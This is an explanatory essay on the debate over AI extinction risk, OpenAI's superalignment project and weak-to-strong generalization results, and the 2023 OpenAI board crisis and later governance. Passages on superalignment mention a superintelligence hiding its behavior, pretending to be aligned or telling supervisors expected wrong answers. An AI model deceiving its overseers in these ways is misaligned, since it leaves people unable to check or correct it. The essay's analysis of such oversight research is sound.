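Jenna Burrell, the director of research at the institute Data & Society, told Heaven that talk of extinction was a way to "skim over" what AI was already doing. Heaven's examples of present harms included discriminatory hiring software and misinformation. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, worried that security and safety were becoming the narrow frame for policy. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told Heikkilä that people normally weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by its cost, but that those worried about extinction had made the cost infinite, so no other risk could compare.

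That describes some arguments about all future generations, but the case for concern doesn't depend on infinite stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely extinction is.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings draw attention away from other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times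 so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not used | +0.25* |
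| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not used | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about anything else. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics, and it just missed statistical significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

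This is good evidence about readers, but Myers West was talking about policy. Participants can rate every danger highly, but a regulator who assigns ten inspectors to one problem has ten fewer for the rest. The experiments also could not show which stories editors drop to cover extinction, or whom ministers invite to advise them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

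The evidence on institutions is mixed. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they accepted that some distraction was possible. They noted that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Häggström cites an early review by Grunewald, which found that attention to AI ethics and funding for it rose during 2023, though many other things changed that year too.

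In 2025, however, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is close to what Myers West feared, although the new priorities were crime and national security more than extinction.

### Does it serve the companies?

Chollet thought fear was good advertising, telling Heaven that if a company wants people to see its work as powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". Burrell suspected a political motive, since real regulation was approaching and executives could agree with regulators about a distant danger without giving up any present business. Yann LeCun accused OpenAI of wanting rules that would "slam the door" on competitors. Heikkilä pointed out that LeCun's employer, Meta, was relying on openly shared models to catch up, so it had an interest in the opposite conclusion.

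A motive for saying something does not make it false, and many signatories were academics with nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the warnings attracted investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation.

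Burrell's suspicion has held up better than Chollet's. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks in 2024. Executives may have sincerely feared the danger and still preferred rules that placed few demands on their companies. But the theory does not explain why some employees have attacked their own companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development.

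### Is it just a good story?

"Ghost stories are contagious," Whittaker said, and Chollet agreed that existential risk "has always been a good story". Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. These effects may explain why the idea spread, but true warnings can spread in the same ways.

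The history of safety resignations supports the critics on this point. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days, while Jacob Coxon's in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since many Americans had turned against AI data centers that spring. View counts are therefore a poor guide to how strong the argument was.

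### The dispute in autumn 2026

Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite after six weeks on the job.

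More experienced colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as extinction at 5%, with no ten-year limit. Both figures are personal judgments, and Hubinger's position does not make his a measurement. Politicians still reacted quickly, with Senator Ted Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell".

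The critics returned to their 2023 arguments. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. That is hard to reconcile with a resignation accompanied by accusations against two of the industry's leading companies. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) restated the case that AI is already causing harm and added that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages its use in war and health care before it is ready. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another than of AI killing everyone.

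MIT Technology Review held an online event for subscribers on whether AI would kill everyone, and received more questions than it could answer in half an hour. The follow-up, *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered*, appeared on 18 September. Grace Huckins, an AI reporter, thought extinction unlikely but was unsettled by how accurate the pessimists' forecasts about AI's abilities and alignment had been in the past few years. Huckins wrote that this record did not mean their worst predictions would come true, but was reason enough to take them seriously.

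A second answer is apparently Heaven's, since the introduction names only him and Huckins as respondents. He flatly ruled out AI killing everyone but accepted that it might kill some people, perhaps through a swarm of agents attacking critical infrastructure, and said such scenarios seemed less far-fetched than they once had. He thought it unlikely that AI would design a deadly pathogen or cause an economic collapse leading to war and famine.

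In 2023 Heaven called these futures a string of what-ifs that sounded like science fiction, and spent most of his article on why people believed in them. Three years later he and Huckins addressed the question directly in the magazine, and they disagreed. Huckins has the stronger argument. To rule out extinction, Heaven would have to show that at least one step is impossible, and the steps have become more plausible since 2023. Someone who began by giving each of the four steps a 50% chance would have put extinction at about 6%. If they have since raised the chances that people will build a superintelligence and that it would do harm if uncontrolled to 90% each, they would now put extinction at about 20%. The pessimists' record provides much less evidence about the other two steps, whether people would lose control and whether everyone would die.

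## What did the magazine report about OpenAI's superintelligence plans and its board crisis?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, helped start a project to control superintelligence and later told Sam Altman that the board had fired him. Heaven's *Rogue superintelligence and merging with machines* (2023), a long interview with Sutskever, came out on 26 October, three weeks before the firing.

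Sutskever grew up in Jerusalem and later moved to Canada. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's graduate students, built AlexNet. Its success at recognizing objects in photographs persuaded much of the field that neural networks worked. Sutskever worked briefly at Google before helping to found OpenAI.

In the interview he explained why he had turned from the next GPT to controlling superintelligence: "I'm doing it for my own self-interest." *What's next for OpenAI* (Heikkilä, 2023) also quoted this remark.

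Sutskever reasoned that if a brain can do something, a large enough artificial network should be able to do something similar. As an example of a machine exceeding human ability, he cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it made a move that commentators thought was a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine insight like that in every field. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself. AlphaGo showed that machines can surpass people at a task like this, and the rest of Sutskever's case depended on the comparison with brains.

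He hoped that a superintelligence would see people as parents see their children. Hinton proposed much the same thing two years later.

Heaven also asked about a February 2022 post in which Sutskever had suggested that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, had replied that a field of wheat might likewise be slightly pasta. Sutskever said he had not been joking. He compared a chatbot to a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical mind that forms briefly from random fluctuations of matter and then vanishes. He thought something might be there while the network is running, but he was not sure. The comparison illustrates how briefly such a mind would last, but gives no reason to think it exists.

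As the interview ended, Sutskever added that even if people solve the problem of rogue AI, they may struggle to find a place in a world of smarter machines. He thought many might choose to become part AI to keep up, and said he might do it himself. Heaven found a lot of this wild, but less so than he would have a year or two earlier.

### The four-year plan

OpenAI had announced its superalignment team on 5 July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody yet knew how to control it. Leike told Heaven that existing methods assume people can reliably judge what an AI system is doing, but people could not do this for systems much smarter than themselves.

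OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to run it on aligning stronger systems. The company's own researchers would have to align this first system themselves. They planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and to study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. They would also search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the network, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

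The difficulty is that people must trust the first automated researcher before they can rely on its work. Aiming for roughly human ability makes this easier, because people could still check a lot of that work, though perhaps not as fast as the researcher produced it.

The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and said that a solution would have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. Heaven reported that OpenAI would give the project a fifth of its computing resources, but OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the total.

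Heaven quoted three critics who mocked the announcement online. Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at Mozilla, found it grand and empty. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face joked that her alignment was bigger than OpenAI's. Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, shuddered at the thought of ChatGPT being even better aligned with OpenAI's technologists. Gebru's jibe raises the same problem as Hinton's example of an obedient robot army, which is that the wrong people may be giving the orders.

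### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team published its first results in December. Nobody can yet watch people supervise a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the people and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task with correct answers, then have it answer new questions. It makes many mistakes.
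2. Train a large model, the student, on those imperfect answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do. This score is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the share is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 15 ÷ 30, or one half. A student that matched its teacher would score zero.

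A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in its original training. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some ability to tell whether a program does what the user asked. The teacher's answers then only need to show it which task to do. But the student may also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. They also tested other methods on tasks that this one did not suit.

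| Task | Share of gap recovered with simple training | With the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half; about 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student | Nearly 80% for that same pair, using the confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the training along |
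| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Roughly 10–20 points higher after extra training on the conversations themselves |

The method Burns and colleagues tested did worst on reward modeling, which means predicting which of several answers a person would prefer. This was the task closest to how companies align their models, because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on it. They concluded that human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

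Heaven's *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to* (2023) fairly called the results mixed, but got a key number wrong. He wrote that GPT-4 performed "20% to 70% better than GPT-2" on the language tasks. These were two-choice questions, so guessing gets about half right. If a teacher scored 60%, a student that did 70% better would score 102%. Heaven's range almost certainly refers to the share of the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues reported shares above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. In the example above, the student recovers half the gap but does only 25% better than its teacher.

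Heaven also named GPT-2 itself as the teacher. The team actually used small models from GPT-4's own family, including some of about GPT-2's ability.

### From models to people

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to give the answers its supervisors expect, even wrong ones, whereas the student models had no special practice at imitating smaller models. The students had also read human text that probably covered many of the test questions, at least indirectly, but a superintelligence may have knowledge that no human wrote down, which could be harder to draw out.

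Thilo Hagendorff, an AI researcher at the University of Stuttgart, told Heaven that GPT-2 might be too dumb to be a good teacher, and wondered what would happen with GPT-3. The paper partly addresses this, since the team tried teachers of many sizes and the better ones usually helped students recover more of the gap. His more serious objection was that a superintelligence might hide its true behavior and pretend to be aligned. The experiment did not test for deception. The researchers also had an answer key, which people supervising a real superintelligence on problems beyond them would lack, so they would have no ceiling score to put into the formula.

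Hagendorff still praised OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiments, and others have since built on the method. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers an explanation for the gains, based on 12 pairs of openly available models. A student that would score 60% alone can reach 75% with a teacher that scores 70%, because the two models have learned different things. This is limited encouragement for superalignment, because a superintelligence might have little to learn from people except what they want.

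*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes mathematically how a weak teacher model brings out what a strong student model has already learned. But its strong model has only two layers and is far simpler than GPT-4. Whether the effect would hold for a superintelligence is still unknown.

### How the team ended

Along with the paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's own team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It received a far smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. One of these people said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

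Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, about ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had been given lower priority than products. Other groups at OpenAI took over parts of the work. Sutskever, who had lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

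### The five days in November

- **Friday 17 November:** Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was out. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit.
- **Saturday 18 November:** Murati tried to bring both men back, while staff demanded that the board resign. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge.
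- **Sunday 19 November:** The board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.
- **Monday 20 November:** More than 500 employees threatened to join them unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed the letter too, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.
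- **Tuesday 21–Wednesday 22 November:** OpenAI announced overnight that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

In Heikkilä's newsletter that Monday, she and Heaven called the firing an "AI-safety coup". They thought OpenAI might slow its product work under Shear and concentrate on superalignment, and that Microsoft had come out ahead. Altman returned within two days, so their prediction about OpenAI under Shear was never tested.

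The newsletter quoted an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, from the week before Altman's firing. Nadella called Microsoft and OpenAI "codependent". He said OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing systems and Microsoft relied on OpenAI for models. This helps explain why the board lost. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft could offer the staff both jobs and the computers they needed.

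### Was it an AI-safety coup?

The board's statement did not mention safety. The new board commissioned an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The former directors have said much the same about trust, but they connect it to safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She later testified by video in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) quoted her as saying there was "no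 one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. By then he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to his testimony in May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said that such conduct did not help any grand goal, including creating safe AGI.

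The best evidence for the magazine's label comes from Murati. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported her testimony that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, so the directors had read about it before they fired Altman. But Sutskever had relied only on Murati's account. In an October 2025 deposition, he admitted that he had not checked with the lawyer concerned and said the case had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

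These witnesses have their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both run rival AI companies, but Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, which gave him a strong reason not to damage it. Altman rejected the accusations and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the accusations were true.

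The label is therefore misleading about the cause. The directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and safety was one of the subjects on which they thought he had misled people. They have not cited a dangerous model or a dispute over superalignment as the trigger. Their distrust mattered more at OpenAI than it would have elsewhere, because the board existed to protect the mission and depended on the chief executive for information.

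"Coup" is also an odd word for directors using a power they legally had, though they acted secretly. Sutskever said in his deposition that he waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, and that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it might leak.

Concern about the mission probably had more influence on what happened after the firing. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever disagreed. He and Murati, two of Altman's most important critics, both signed the staff letter calling for his return. Sutskever said he signed to save the company. Murati was the first to sign, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about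 OpenAI.

### Who controls OpenAI now

The nonprofit still formally controls OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. This power comes from a special share, so the foundation would keep control even if it sold its whole stake, as Bracy (2026) and her coauthor, Orson Aguilar, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both lead groups in a coalition critical of the restructuring.

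The foundation's safety committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. California's attorney general secured this power for the committee in an agreement with OpenAI. But Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The foundation's and the company's boards have mostly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of OpenAI, counts 11 foundation directors, all but two of whom also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment researcher, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that two bank chiefs had joined OpenAI's boards in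 July, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027.

The foundation would also lose a lot if the company's value fell. Its holdings were worth $167 billion by December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Those directors could still legally dismiss Altman, but they could no more stop the staff from leaving with him than the 2023 board could.
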